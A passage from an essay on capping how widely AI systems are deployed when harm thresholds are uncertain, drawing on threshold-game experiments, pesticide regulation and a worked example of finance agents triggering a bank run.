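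Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between these two versions. Suppose the other players contribute enough to bring the total close to the top of the range. Contributing another expensive chip costs a player €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is w chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w, which is worth €15 ÷ w. The chip is therefore worth contributing only if w is less than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, so it is worth contributing when the range is 10 but not when it is 20.

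The same calculation works for the finance agents. Suppose each company would lose £20 million in claims and lost business if the two agents together passed the bank's threshold, and each percentage point of deposits is worth £2 million to it. Cutting back is then worthwhile for a company only if the threshold is known to within a range of less than 10 percentage points. The invented bank's threshold was anywhere from 10.7% to 25%, depending on the scenario, a range of about 14 points, so each company would rather take the chance. A supervisor could change this by narrowing the range to less than 10 points, or by adding a £10 million fine, which would make cuts worthwhile up to a range of 15 points.

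Students playing once for small sums differ from companies, and two firms that deal with each other for years would probably cooperate more easily than ten strangers. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a longer game, in which 40 groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others were told only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these received a warning that narrowed the range.

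Narrowing the threshold's possible range to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help. A vague warning that AI use is approaching some dangerous level may therefore achieve very little, and even a precise one may come after cooperation has broken down. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a target halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final target, which supports setting interim limits well before the dangerous level.

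These results also suggest first funding research into the share at which the bank fails, because a better estimate of that share would probably do more for cooperation than a better estimate of the damage. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated even when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, as long as they knew where the threshold was.

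### Pesticides approved one product at a time

Pesticide regulators have faced the problem of scale for much longer. They approve each product after laboratory tests and field trials, and farmers then spread it over whole landscapes. In *Toward Pesticidovigilance* (2017), Milner and Boyd argued that it is wrong to assume a chemical that passes these tests is harmless at industrial scale. They pointed out that regulators set no limit on the total amount used across a landscape and do little to monitor the effects. They proposed monitoring pesticides after approval, much as health authorities monitor medicines.

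Approving products separately can also miss what they do together. Ten pesticides can each be within their own limit, as both finance agents were, and still harm bees when combined. If each leaves a fifth of the harmful dose and their effects add up, a field treated with all ten contains twice that dose.

The precedent supports monitoring AI systems after release, but copying the system used for medicines would not be enough. That system relies heavily on doctors and patients reporting side effects, and near a tipping threshold there may be no harm to report yet. So evaluators also have to track how much a model is used. This should be easier for AI than for pesticides, since a developer that runs its own model can count its uses every day. But AI use can double in months, which leaves evaluators much less time to act on the results.

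### Objections to limits on scale

One complaint is that limits penalize better products. The best finance agent will attract the most customers and reach the limit first, while a worse competitor keeps growing. This is a real drawback, but the developer can often raise the limit by changing the product. If the agent in the stress test moved only 30% of its customers' money when a headline appeared, instead of 60%, the bank would pass at up to 13.3% of deposits rather than 7.1%. Up to that share, the first withdrawals would leave the bank with at least £500 million, so the second headline would never appear. The complaint is much stronger when a system replaces something more dangerous. Capping the miles Waymo's cars drive would probably lead to more injuries, so a regulator should limit their injury rate instead.

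Users who can't get one system may also switch to a riskier one. Suppose a single agent manages 30% of the bank's deposits and would move 60% of that money, or £1.8 billion. If a regulator caps the agent's share at 25% and the displaced customers all switch to an agent that would move 90%, withdrawals rise to £1.95 billion, so the cap makes the bank less safe. In this example, the cap reduces withdrawals only if fewer than two-thirds of the displaced customers switch (assuming the rest leave their money where it is). An evaluator should therefore find out where users would go before recommending a limit, and the limit should cover every agent that reacts to the same signal.

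Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can cap its use and the developer can't take it back. The evaluator therefore has to judge such models before release and assume the largest plausible scale of use. This strict standard would stop some useful models from being released for download. A developer can soften it by first offering the model only through its own service, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists as a possible safeguard, and measuring how people use it. After release, limits have to apply where the harm would occur. For example, a bank can spread large automated transfers over several days, whichever model was used, and a court can charge a fee for each claim.

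Evaluators also usually have no power over the market. Mehta suggests that two American agencies collect and assess AI incident reports, but acknowledges that neither can currently require companies to report or enforce reporting rules. An evaluator can still publish a limit for others to apply. A bank supervisor can make a bank hold more cash without any authority over AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI and clarify which AI risks insurance covers. A public hospital could then write a deployment limit into its contract, and an insurer could refuse to cover losses from deployment beyond that limit. No institution would be in charge of some remaining risks, such as malicious instructions that spread between people's personal assistants.

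The hardest objection is that any limit is arbitrary when the threshold is unknown. An evaluator can at least show which assumptions the limit follows from. Suppose the bank's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 25% of deposits, and a scare that would push the bank over it happens in 2% of years. Raising the limit by one percentage point then adds a one-in-15 chance of passing the threshold, which adds about 0.13 percentage points to the yearly chance that the bank fails. If that extra point is worth £4 million a year to users, raising the limit is justified only if a failure would cost less than £3 billion, and the same reasoning would then justify going up to 25%. If a failure would cost more than that, the limit should be 10%.

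Someone still has to estimate the cost of a bank failure and the chance of a scare, so the limit in this example remains uncertain. But people who disagree with it can see which estimate they dispute, and the evaluator can revise it when better data are available. A published limit also gives companies a definite number to coordinate on, as the known threshold did for Barrett and Dannenberg's groups. Companies that exceed the limit need to face a penalty, because a company that passes a cautious limit will usually see nothing bad happen. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly argue that when a climate threshold is too uncertain to deter countries by itself, climate agreements need a way to enforce restraint, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.
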